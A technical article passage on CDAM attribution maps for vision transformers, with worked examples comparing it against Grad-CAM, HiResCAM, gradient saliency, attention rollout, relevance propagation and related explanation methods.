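The derivation assumed projections without biases, but many vision transformers have them. Eqxvision's *Vision Transformer*, which is a port of DINO's model code, includes them by default. With a key bias $b_K$ and a value bias $b_V$, the score of a patch token in a single head becomes

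$$S_{i,c} = A_i \left[ (V_i - b_V) \cdot u + \left(s_i - \frac{q_{\mathrm{CLS}} \cdot b_K}{\sqrt{d}}\right)(V_i - z) \cdot u \right].$$

The attention weight still multiplies everything. The biases stay the same when the token grows, so they drop out of the two places where the token's size matters. A query bias needs no correction because it is part of the [CLS] query, which a patch token can't change in this layer.

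The attention weights sum to 1, so the value bias reaches the output in full whatever the individual weights are. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) argue in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* that the value bias matters more to a model than the query bias does. CDAM doesn't credit the value bias's contribution to any patch, which seems reasonable because the bias is the same in every image.

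The key bias is a bigger problem because the CDAM score depends on how much of $s_i$ comes from the token itself and how much comes from the bias, while attention does not. The bias adds the same amount to every token's attention score, and softmax ignores such a shift. Namazifar and colleagues prove that removing the key bias does not affect the attention module, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) makes the same point.

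In the example of the cat's paw, suppose that 1.5 of every attention score came from the key bias. The network would compute the same attention scores, weights and logit for this image. But the part of the paw's attention score that comes from the token would be 0 instead of 1.5, so the competition term would disappear and the paw's CDAM score would be +0.11 instead of −0.45, which would turn the patch from blue to orange.

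Anything all tokens share can have a similar effect. For example, layer normalisation adds the same learned shift to every token, which adds the same amount to every attention score. This can't change the attention weights, but CDAM still includes the shift in the competition term because it is part of the token. A negative score that depends on the competition term is therefore weaker evidence than one that the value term alone makes negative.

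### What several heads change

*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) states the softmax result separately for every head and layer. For the six heads of ViT-S/8, again without biases, the CDAM score is the sum

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_{h=1}^{6} A_i^{h} \left[ V_i^{h} \cdot u^{h} + s_i^{h}\,(V_i^{h} - z^{h}) \cdot u^{h} \right],$$

where $u^h$ is the gradient of the class logit with respect to the output of head $h$.

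A token with zero average attention still gets a score of zero, because attention weights are never negative and so its weight must be zero in every head. But a CDAM score is no longer the average attention times a single measure of relevance, because a token's attention weight and relevance can both vary between heads.

Suppose that, for each of two tokens, the bracket is 5 in one head and −1 in each of the other five. The first token has a weight of 0.02 in the head where the bracket is 5 and almost none in the others. The second has a weight of 0.0033 in every head. Both have the same value in the averaged attention map, but the first has a CDAM score of 0.1 and the second has a score of 0, because the positive contribution from one head cancels the negative contributions from the other five. A neutral patch in the map can therefore mean either that the patch received little attention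 or that the heads' contributions cancelled out.

Brocki and colleagues also note that having several heads complicates the interpretation, but they say it still holds because each head's contribution is proportional to its own attention. The competition term is also proportional to the head's own attention. "Attention times relevance" is therefore accurate within each head, provided that relevance includes the competition for attention.

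### Should the competition term be in the score?

Other researchers have removed the competition term on purpose. Their reason is that products of activation and gradient should add up to the output that they explain, and the competition term prevents this. With one head and no biases, the value terms of all tokens add up to exactly $z \cdot u$. If one again ignores the changes that [CLS] would make to its own query, the competition terms add

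$$\sum_i A_i\, s_i\, (V_i - z) \cdot u,$$

which is the covariance between attention scores and support, weighted by attention. Ali and colleagues derived this extra amount and expect it to be different from zero in general, since the scores and the contents both depend on the same tokens.

In the example with the cat and the dog, the three value terms for "cat" add up to 0.84, while the CDAM scores add up to 1.25. For "dog", the two sums have opposite signs. The weighted sum of the patches' content contributes +0.13 to the logit, but the CDAM scores add up to −0.21. The cat patch has the highest attention score and the lowest support for "dog", which makes the covariance between attention score and support negative.

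Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, explain the general problem as double counting. If a network multiplies two quantities that each depend linearly on the input, then multiplying the input by the gradient counts the result once through each quantity and gives twice the correct total. Attention also multiplies two such input-dependent quantities, its weights and its values, although softmax makes the error less regular than a doubling. LibraGrad avoids the error by letting gradients pass only through the values, as Ali and colleagues had done earlier.

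Ali and colleagues' tests suggest that this choice matters less than one might expect from the worked example. On nine datasets, mostly of text, they started with an empty input and restored the parts in order of their scores. If the scores are good, the probability of the correct class rises quickly. Treating attention weights as constants improved the results on six datasets, worsened them on two and left one unchanged, with no change larger than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting layer normalisation alone improved the results on all nine, by up to 0.083.

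LibraGrad's results on vision transformers are harder to interpret because Mehri and colleagues changed layer normalisation and the activation functions at the same time. Their corrections raised the average score for the product of input and gradient from 37.0 to 38.1 in a deletion test on four image collections, although the score on one of them, a set of medical X-rays, fell from 25.5 to 21.6. The average rose from 48.1 to 62.8 for a method that adds up such products over all layers, along with the contributions of biases.

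None of these results applies directly to CDAM. Both groups changed the gradients throughout the network, whereas CDAM uses only the last block and already avoids the collapse at the layer normalisation before it. A direct test would compare ordinary CDAM maps with maps of the value term alone.

One reason to keep the competition term is that tokens do compete for attention. Without it, the cat's paw would score +0.11, even though removing the paw would raise the logit. The full score is therefore better for predicting what happens when one strengthens or weakens a whole token, while the value term is better for showing whether the content a token passes on supports the class.

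## How does the map differ from gradient saliency traced back to the pixels?

Gradient saliency methods trace a class score back to the input image. One of them, years older than CDAM, multiplies pixels by their gradients, as CDAM does with activations. CDAM traces the score back only to the last attention layer, which avoids most of the layers that distort gradients in a transformer, but its map can't show anything smaller than a patch or account for the first eleven blocks. The widely used Grad-CAM can start from the same tokens as CDAM, but it averages the gradients over the image and so loses the connection to attention.

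### Four ways to score pixels

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the class logit with respect to each of them:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}.$$

The sign of a pixel's gradient is hard to interpret. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a white ball on a dark background can have positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball". They got clearer pictures on ImageNet by taking absolute values, but this removes any distinction between evidence for and against the class.

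The plain gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes. Input × gradient estimates the contribution by multiplying each value by its gradient. The score of pixel $p$ is the sum over its three colour values:

$$R_{p,c} = \sum_{a=1}^{3} x_{pa}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{pa}}.$$

Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value is CDAM's formula with pixels in place of tokens and 3 colour values in place of 384 components. A pixel value of zero always gets a score of zero, so if 0 stands for black, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. For the many classifiers that first subtract an average colour from the image, the colour that can't show up is a mid-tone. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that the product can copy an edge from the photograph into the map where the gradient has no edge. Black objects are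 less of a problem for CDAM because layer normalisation gives all tokens a similar spread, so a black patch's token is about as large as any other.

SmoothGrad reduces visual noise by averaging the gradients of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \text{noise}_k).$$

Smilkov and colleagues motivated this with a small experiment. They changed a photograph gradually, by an amount too small for a person to notice, and tracked the gradient at a single pixel. The gradient fluctuated strongly, even though the network classified every version correctly. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the image's range of values worked well. Among 200 photographs they inspected, the averaged maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They judged coherence by eye, and the network was convolutional.

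*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the method's random noise pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, so the average includes images that can't exist, which adds more noise. The paper puts the proportion of this added noise at up to 12.62 percent. Smooth CDAM adds noise to tokens instead of pixels. Tokens have no fixed range, but the noise can still produce tokens that no photograph would.

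Integrated gradients averages over a path from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{p,c} = \sum_{a=1}^{3}(x_{pa} - x'_{pa})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{pa}}\,d\alpha.$$

A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the path, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. A pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of zero, so a black baseline hides the black ball again.

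### What CDAM gains and loses by stopping early

Pixel methods trace the gradient back through the whole network, while CDAM treats the token table $T$ as the input. In ViT-S/8, a gradient traced to the pixels passes through 12 attention layers, 25 layer normalisations and 12 two-layer networks. CDAM's gradient passes through one attention layer, two layer normalisations and one two-layer network.

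The first gain is that the map depends more visibly on the class. Evidence for this came from convolutional networks well before CDAM. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compared maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the pixel gradient, produced nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer", while maps from the last convolutional layer separated the two animals. Maps from shallower layers distinguished the classes much less well. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) attributes the weakness of pixel maps to "shattered" gradients, which vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they look like white noise.

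Brocki and colleagues show a similar contrast in a vision transformer. For a photo of a burger and a hot dog, the maps from input × gradient and integrated gradients hardly seem to change when the target class changes, while CDAM's map clearly does. Pictures can exaggerate the difference, since both pixel methods respond to the class in numerical tests.

CDAM has lower resolution than a saliency map traced back to the pixels. It gives 784 scores for a photograph of 50,176 pixels, or one for every 64. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their own coarse map located a cat but was too blurred to show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" and not some other cat. They therefore enlarged the map and multiplied it by a Guided Backpropagation map, which brought out the stripes and pointed ears.

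One could combine CDAM with a pixel map in the same way, but the added detail may come from the photograph rather than the network's computation. Draelos and Carin cite an earlier finding that Guided Backpropagation, its combination with Grad-CAM, and input × gradient all produce convincing maps even when random values replace the network's learned parameters. In the same test, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did depend on the learned parameters.

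The map also does not account for the earlier blocks. If one of them copied information about the water into the fish's tokens, a pixel gradient could in principle lead back to the water, provided the gradient is still meaningful when it reaches the pixels.

### Where gradients go wrong in a transformer

Mehri and colleagues give a reason why pixel gradients work in convolutional networks but fail in transformers. Near any image, a classical convolutional network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, behaves like a linear function plus a constant. Its output therefore exactly equals the sum of its inputs and biases, each multiplied by its gradient. This equality doesn't hold in transformers because they multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, which causes the double counting in attention and the collapse at layer normalisation. Further multiplications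 tend to worsen existing errors.

LibraGrad, a set of corrections to the gradients, was tested on seven transformers from different families, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The test covered up the parts of each image from most to least important and measured how much accuracy fell. Higher scores are better, and a random order scored 25.4 on average. Input × gradient scored only 30.7, while the same method with corrected gradients scored 45.1.

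Integrated gradients with 50 steps scored 32.1. Averaging over a path gained 1.4 points, while correcting the gradients gained 14.4. This suggests that the main problem in transformers is a systematic error that is much the same at every step, rather than random fluctuation, which averaging would reduce. The 50-step approximation also lacked completeness, meaning that its scores did not add up to the total they should. In a check on 100 photographs, they missed that total by 6.2 on average, and Mehri and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps can rule out such errors.

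They also switched off individual corrections on one model, EVA2-S. For this they used FullGrad+, which adds up the products of activation and gradient from every layer and also includes the biases:

| Corrections to the gradient | Deletion score |
|---|---:|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except activation functions | 71.6 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except attention and layer normalisation | 61.2 |
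| All except layer normalisation | 49.9 |
| None | 48.0 |

Correcting layer normalisation matters most, and leaving it uncorrected removes almost the entire benefit. When layer normalisation is uncorrected, the score is higher if attention is uncorrected too, so the harm from each layer doesn't simply add up. The corrections also helped MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, so attention isn't the only source of the problem.

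These results support CDAM's early stop, which skips 23 of the 25 layer normalisations. The remaining two act on [CLS] after it has received the patches' contributions. They cancel changes in the size of [CLS], but a patch usually also changes the direction of [CLS], so the patch's score doesn't collapse as it would before the last attention layer. CDAM doesn't correct the attention layer itself, so the scores contain the competition term.

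### Stopping somewhere in between

The last attention layer and the pixels are not the only places to stop. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, an earlier paper from the same group, compute a map from each layer in the second half of the network and add them up. With input × gradient as the underlying method, the score of token $i$ is

$$R_{i,c} = \sum_{l=m}^{L-1}\sum_j x^{(l)}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x^{(l)}_{ij}}, \qquad m = \left\lceil \frac{L}{2} \right\rceil,$$

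where $x^{(l)}$ is the table of tokens that enters layer $l$ and the numbering starts at 0. In a model with twelve blocks, the sum covers the last six.

The first half of the layers was skipped because maps traced back to the early layers were noisy. This happened even with DecompX, which splits each token into contributions and follows them forward through the network instead of using gradients. Starting later improved its maps considerably, but the best starting layer was hard to choose. When the researchers dropped layers from the sum one at a time, the first layer and the middle one stood out as starting points.

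The evaluation covered three models: EVA Large, ViT-B/8 and a ViT-B trained to recognise abnormal bone X-rays. It used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 X-rays. DecompX with SkipPLUS beat every other method tested by a clear margin, except when images were rebuilt for EVA Large by inserting the most important patches first, where it was competitive. Input × gradient with SkipPLUS was also among the stronger methods.

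SkipPLUS starts each map from the tokens before layer normalisation, where the input × gradient products for the final block are close to zero for every patch. Nearly all of its input × gradient map must therefore come from the preceding five blocks, which CDAM ignores. If the map is good, those blocks contain useful information about which patches matter.

The LibraGrad results are consistent with this. Correcting the gradients raised FullGrad+, which combines all layers, from 40.6 to 64.2 on average, compared with 45.1 for corrected input × gradient at the pixels alone. Early layers may do less harm in a combined map if the gradients that reach them are sound. Stopping before those layers is a simple way to avoid bad gradients, but repairing the gradients allows the map to include more of the network.

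Newer methods also tend to use several layers. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025) takes the gradient with respect to each layer's attention map, uses that gradient itself as the measure of importance, and merges the results across layers. Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on related methods and see a general shift from single-layer maps to maps that combine many layers.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes GradSkip, which starts from activations and gradients in the last layer and works backwards. In every block, it divides a token's relevance between the attention layer and the residual connection, depending on which has more influence. On ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled regions, its maps overlapped with the correct regions 53.94 percent more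 than those of the second-best method. It needed less than a fourteenth of the computation used by the best earlier methods for classification.

Buratti and colleagues say unstable gradients are the main weakness of gradient methods in deep transformers, and GradSkip rescales each layer's gradients to the same overall size. But this rescaling can hardly explain the good results, because the starting scores, the attention head weights and the split between attention and residual connection are all ratios, so a factor that multiplies every gradient in a layer cancels out. The gains more likely come from how the method weights heads and handles residual connections.

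Unlike CDAM's scores, GradSkip's starting scores also use absolute values. The earlier example token had CDAM scores of 1.1 for "tench" and −0.2 for "golden retriever". With absolute values, and before GradSkip divides by the total over all tokens, its scores would be 1.1 and 0.8. The token would appear relevant to both classes, and the scores would no longer show that it is evidence against "golden retriever".

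### Grad-CAM for vision transformers

Grad-CAM is still common in work with vision transformers. For example, *Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification of Benign and Malignant Lung Nodules* (Qasrawi, AbuGhoush and colleagues, 2026) used it to examine a ViT-S that classified chest scans from 264 patients. The maps highlighted nodules in some scans and in others showed that the program had selected the wrong slice.

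Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps, or channels, each of which records where in the image some feature is present. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, which is the average gradient over all positions, and then adds up the weighted channels. Applied to the token table, with each of the 384 components as a channel and $N$ patches as positions, the formulas are

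$$\alpha_{j,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}, \qquad G_{i,c} = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(\sum_j \alpha_{j,c}\,T_{ij}\right).$$

Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative scores to zero because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only features that raise the class score. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. CDAM keeps negative scores. More importantly, it multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the gradient averaged over all patches.

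#### Which tokens does it use?

Brocki and colleagues write that Grad-CAM for vision transformers carries gradients back to the outputs of the last attention layer, and they refer to Jacob Gildenblat's software, pytorch-grad-cam. The software's *Introduction* instead recommends `model.blocks[-1].norm1`, the layer normalisation at the start of the last block. That normalisation's output is the input of the last attention layer, the same table $T$ that CDAM uses. MMPretrain's *cam visualization* gives the equivalent layer as its example for vision transformers.

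The distinction matters because the attention layer's outputs for the patches, like those of the whole block, have gradients of zero. If the program discards [CLS] before averaging, the whole map is blank. Brocki and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps were not blank, so the description in their paper may be a mistake. If both methods start from $T$, any difference between their maps comes from how they combine gradients and activations, and from the ReLU.

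#### How averaging removes attention

For a single attention head, the gradient at patch token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_i} = A_i\left[\,p + \big((V_i - z)\cdot u\big)\,k\,\right].$$

Here $p$ is the direction of change that increases a token's support for the class, and $k$ is the direction that increases its attention score. Both are the same for every token. The factor $A_i$ makes the gradient small for tokens that receive little attention from [CLS], and CDAM keeps this factor because it uses each token's own gradient.

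Averaging removes it. Leave aside the attention that [CLS] gives to itself, so that the patches' weights add up to 1. The part with $p$ then adds up to $p$ however the attention is distributed. The part with $k$ adds up to zero, because $z$ is the weighted average of the values and the weighted deviations from an average always cancel. The channel weights are therefore just $p/N$, and without biases Grad-CAM's score before the ReLU is

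$$\sum_j \alpha_{j,c}\,T_{ij} = \frac{V_i \cdot u}{N}.$$

This is the token's support for the class, not weighted by attention. The same cancellation happens in each head of a multi-head model. Grad-CAM at this layer therefore shows which tokens contain evidence for the class, whether or not [CLS] attends to them.

In a small example, an image has two patches, fish and water, and each token has two components. The first component is the token's support for "tench", and the second is its attention score, so $p = (1, 0)$ and $k = (0, 1)$. The logit is the attention-weighted average of the tokens' support.

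| Patch | Token | Attention | Gradient | CDAM score | Grad-CAM score |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Fish | (1, 3) | 0.982 | (0.982, −0.018) | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| Water | (2, −1) | 0.018 | (0.018, 0.018) | 0.02 | 1.0 |

The average gradient is (0.5, 0). Grad-CAM applies it to both tokens and scores the water twice as high as the fish, although [CLS] gets less than 2 percent of its information from the water. CDAM scores the fish about 50 times as high as the water. Setting the fish token to zero would lower the logit by 0.48, compared with only 0.07 for the water token, so CDAM ranks the two correctly here.

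Grad-CAM can still highlight the right object if the patches with the most evidence for a class are also the ones that [CLS] attends to. But its maps aren't necessarily blank where the attention map is, which may be why they are much less sparse than CDAM's. Cheng shows examples in which Grad-CAM, applied to a transformer, doesn't highlight the target at all.

#### HiResCAM and CDAM

Draelos and Carin had already criticised Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients in convolutional networks. Averaging gives each channel a single weight, which either keeps the channel's pattern or inverts it everywhere, so Grad-CAM can't show that the same feature counts for the class in one place and against it in another. In their experiments on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, Grad-CAM often produced larger and smoother highlights than the network's calculation justified. Averaging does no harm in networks that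 average each channel over all positions before a single linear layer, because the gradient is then the same at every position, but a transformer that classifies from [CLS] doesn't have this structure.

Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies every activation by its own gradient and sums the products over the channels. Applying it to the normalised tokens of the last block gives exactly the CDAM formula. The pytorch-grad-cam library includes HiResCAM, so its users can compute the same products by applying HiResCAM to the recommended layer. To get a full CDAM map, they would have to keep the negative scores, which programs for class activation maps usually discard.

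For convolutional networks that end in one linear layer, HiResCAM's products are guaranteed to be the terms that the network adds up to get the class score, apart from a constant. CDAM has no such guarantee, because its scores are only first-order estimates.

In the LibraGrad tests, HiResCAM's results varied widely between transformers. It scored 59.1 on EVA2-S, against 21.2 for a random order, but only 25.7 on ViT-L, where a random order scored 29.5. Its average rose from 34.2 to 50.6 with corrected gradients. Multiplying token by token is therefore not enough to make a map faithful. The choice of tokens could account for some of the failures, since the products would collapse if they were computed from tokens taken before the last layer normalisation instead of after it.

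## How do other methods make attention depend on the class?

CDAM computes its scores from tokens, and the attention weights affect those scores only through the gradient. Many other class-specific methods for transformers multiply the attention weights by something that depends on the class. Relevance propagation, for example, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. In the last attention layer, this product equals CDAM's value term. The two methods still produce different maps because relevance propagation has no competition term, discards negative scores and uses every layer.

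### Attention rollout

Relevance propagation adds a class signal to attention rollout, an older method that ignores the class. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced rollout for text, to account for tokens exchanging information. If the token at the fish's position has taken in information from the water, attention to that token is partly attention to the water, so rollout divides the credit between the two positions.

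For each block, it averages the attention weights of all tokens over the heads. It then mixes this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results for all $L$ blocks:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}.$$

The map is the [CLS] row of $R$. Each entry adds up all the routes from one patch to [CLS], where each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

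Suppose a network has two blocks and three tokens: [CLS], fish and water. In the second block, [CLS] gives 0.8 of its attention to the fish and 0.2 to the water. In the first block, the fish token gives 0.4 to itself and 0.6 to the water, the water token attends only to itself, and [CLS] attends equally to the fish and the water. Rollout assigns 0.405 to the fish, 0.345 to the water and 0.25 to [CLS], so the fish's lead over the water shrinks from 4 to 1 in the second block to about 1.2 to 1.

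Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention and 0.71 with rollout. In a larger model that classified film reviews, they compared the maps with input gradients, and rollout raised the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13.

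Rollout assumes that only attention moves information and that each residual connection carries exactly half of it. It ignores the values and the two-layer networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, which can differ from what happens to the tokens' states. The formula also doesn't include the class, so the map is the same whichever logit is highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out.

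### Relevance propagation

Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf published two versions of their method. The simpler one, which Brocki and colleagues compare with CDAM, comes from the second paper, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). It works as follows for ViT-S/8:

```
R = identity matrix                     # 785 × 785
for l = 1 to 12:
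    G = gradient of f[c] with respect to A[l]   # same shape as A[l]
    P = A[l] * G                        # entry by entry, in each head
    P = max(P, 0)                       # remove negatives
    M = mean of P over the heads
    R = R + M @ R                       # matrix product
map = reshape(R[0, 1 to 784], 28, 28)
```

An entry of `P` is large if a token receives much attention and more attention to it would raise the class logit. Weighting by the gradient also reduces the influence of heads that hardly affect the class, whereas a plain average weights all heads equally. The update adds `M @ R` to the old `R` because the residual connection adds the attention layer's output to the existing tokens.

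Written as one formula, the result is

$$R = \left(I + \bar{A}^{(L)}\right)\left(I + \bar{A}^{(L-1)}\right)\cdots\left(I + \bar{A}^{(1)}\right),$$

where $\bar{A}^{(l)}$ is the matrix `M` for block $l$. This has the same structure as rollout, except that $\bar{A}^{(l)}$ depends on the class. Multiplying it out for patch $i$ gives

$$R_{\mathrm{CLS},i} = \sum_l \bar{A}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{CLS},i} + \sum_{l>m}\sum_k \bar{A}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{CLS},k}\,\bar{A}^{(m)}_{k,i} + \dots$$

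The first sum covers what the patch passes directly to [CLS] in each block. The second covers routes through one other token, and later sums cover longer routes.

The map therefore depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all the weights and constants in the classifier head would double every gradient. Direct routes would then count twice as much and routes with one stop four times as much, which could change the order of the patches even though the ranking of the classes would stay the same. In CDAM, the same change would double every score and keep the patches in the same order.

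The earlier version, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), multiplies the gradient by a relevance score. To compute this score, it gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and passes this backwards through the network. Each layer divides the relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same. Residual connections can make the shares unstable. If one input contributes 1,000 and the other −999, the output is 1, and the inputs receive shares of 1,000 and −999. The method includes a normalisation step to prevent this. The 2021 version uses the attention weight instead of the relevance, so it needs none of these steps.

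The simplification seems to do little harm. Bousselham and colleagues tested both versions on a ViT-B/16 by erasing parts of ImageNet photographs. When they erased the least important parts first, average accuracy was 55.1 percent with the 2020 version and 55.7 percent with the 2021 version, where higher is better. When they erased the most important parts first, accuracy was 16.4 percent with the 2020 version and 16.8 percent with the 2021 version, where lower is better. Rollout scored 53.1 percent on the first test and 20.1 percent on the second, which is fairly close for a method that ignores the class.

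### Where it overlaps with CDAM

In the last attention layer, [CLS] receives $z = \sum_m A_m V_m$. Let $u$ again be the gradient of the class logit with respect to $z$. For one head, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_i} = V_i \cdot u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A_i\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_i} = A_i\,V_i \cdot u.$$

This is the value term of the CDAM score. Brocki and colleagues got the same formula for CDAM when they dropped the derivatives of the attention weights.

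The competition term is missing because the gradient stops at the attention weights. It measures the effect of raising one weight while all the others stay the same, which can't happen under softmax. CDAM's gradient continues through softmax to the tokens, so it includes how raising one token's attention lowers the attention to the others.

The match is exact only if the value projection has no bias. With a value bias $b_V$, CDAM's value term is $A_i (V_i - b_V)\cdot u$, while attention times gradient uses all of $V_i$. The difference is $A_i\,b_V \cdot u$, the attention weight times a number that is the same for every patch. Relevance propagation therefore adds a scaled copy of the plain attention map to its scores, and this copy has the same shape for every class.

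Removing negative products makes a larger difference. In the earlier example with a cat, a dog and a wall, the value terms for "cat" were 1.21, −0.37 and 0.003. Relevance propagation would set the dog's score to 0, so the map would no longer distinguish the dog, which counts against "cat", from the wall, which hardly matters.

Relevance propagation removes negative values before averaging the heads, so a patch can end up with the wrong sign. Suppose a patch's value term is 0.3 in one head and −0.1 in each of the other five. The sum is −0.2, so the patch's content counts against the class overall. Relevance propagation keeps only the 0.3, divides it by six and gives the patch a score of +0.05.

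Because relevance propagation uses all layers, it can follow information from the water to the fish's token and on to [CLS], which CDAM can't do. But it also needs gradients from the early blocks, where gradients are less reliable, and it adds attention patterns from blocks that may not yet separate the classes. This may be one reason its maps changed less than CDAM's when Brocki and colleagues changed the target class in their tests.

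### Other ways to combine attention and gradients

Several later methods multiply the gradient by something other than the attention weight, or leave the weight out. For text models, *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) multiplies attention by the product of a token's activations and gradients. *Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024) and *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replace softmax with a gentler function. LeGrad (Bousselham and colleagues) uses the gradient alone.

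The table shows the score of patch $i$ in one layer with one head and no biases. For LeGrad, it covers only the [CLS] row. The operation $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative values to 0, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term $\tilde{s}_i$ is the attention score before softmax, rescaled so that the lowest score in the image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The last column applies each formula to the cat, dog and wall patches for the class "cat".

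| Method | Score of patch $i$ | Layers | Cat, dog, wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAM | $A_i[V_i\cdot u + s_i(V_i - z)\cdot u]$ | last | 2.60, −1.38, 0.03 |
| Relevance propagation | $A_i(V_i\cdot u)^+$ | all, multiplied | 1.21, 0, 0.003 |
| AttCAT | $A_i\,h_i\cdot\partial f_c/\partial h_i$ | all, added | – |
| Attention Guided CAM | $\sigma(s_i)(V_i\cdot u)^+$ | all, added | 1.76, 0, 0.03 |
| Grad-ECLIP | $\tilde{s}_i(V_i\cdot u)^+$ | last, for images | 2.00, 0, 0 |
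| LeGrad | $(V_i\cdot u)^+$ | all, averaged | 2.00, 0, 0.10 |

#### AttCAT

AttCAT is the closest to CDAM because it also multiplies activations by their gradients and keeps the signs. Its activations are the tokens $h_i$ that each block outputs. In the sentence "i do not like this movie", it gave "not" a score of 0.72 for negative sentiment and "like" a score of −0.37. A method that removes negative scores couldn't show that "like" counts against the prediction.

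The additional factor $A_i$ makes attention count twice. The gradient of $h_i$ is already small if later tokens give little attention to token $i$, and AttCAT then multiplies by the attention weight of the current layer. Qiang and colleagues found that this helped. They deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On one set of film reviews, the average drop was 0.528 with the factor and 0.406 without it. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, both versions did slightly worse than the 2020 version of relevance propagation.

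Qiang and colleagues also compared the word rankings for different classes. On short film reviews, the correlation between the rankings was 0.018 for AttCAT and 0.336 for the 2020 version of relevance propagation, so AttCAT's ranking changed more with the class. On the question pairs, AttCAT's ranking changed less, with a correlation of 0.349 against 0.222 for relevance propagation.

In the film sentence, AttCAT's scores shrink towards the later layers and are all zero in the last. Qiang and colleagues attribute the decline to tokens becoming more alike as they pass through the network. If the classifier uses only [CLS], a simpler explanation for the zeros in the last layer is that the other output tokens have no gradient.

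Qiang and colleagues expect AttCAT to extend naturally to vision transformers, but the position of layer normalisation would cause a problem. BERT, the text model they used, normalises tokens at the end of each block, whereas ViT-S/8 normalises them at the start of the next step. A direct copy of the formula would therefore use tokens that aren't normalised yet, and the scores would collapse, as CDAM's do when it uses such tokens.

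*Contrast-CAT* (2025), another method for text, subtracts a reference activation from the input's activation, then multiplies the difference by gradient and attention. The reference comes from an input that barely activates the target class. Subtracting a reference in CDAM could reduce its dependence on where a network places the zero point of its tokens, because a constant shared by the activation and the reference would cancel.

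#### Replacing softmax

Leem and Seo designed Attention Guided CAM to locate whole objects. They found that softmax, which exaggerates differences between attention scores, creates isolated bright spots, sometimes in a uniform background. The sigmoid function makes these spots less pronounced. In the example, the wall's attention weight is 5 percent of the cat's, but its sigmoid value is 31 percent of the cat's.

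To justify this, they assume that the derivative of the softmax weight with respect to the sigmoid value is about 1. For a typical patch, it is much smaller. If attention is spread equally over 785 tokens, each weight is about 0.0013, and the derivative is about 0.005 when the attention score is zero. A constant error wouldn't change the map's appearance, but the derivative is larger for tokens with more attention. Setting it to 1 for every token therefore removes much of the information about how strongly the network used each patch.

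The sigmoid also depends on the key bias, which has no effect on softmax. If the bias added 3 to every attention score, the wall's sigmoid value would rise from 31 to 89 percent of the cat's. Grad-ECLIP avoids this problem because it rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, which cancels any amount added to all of them.

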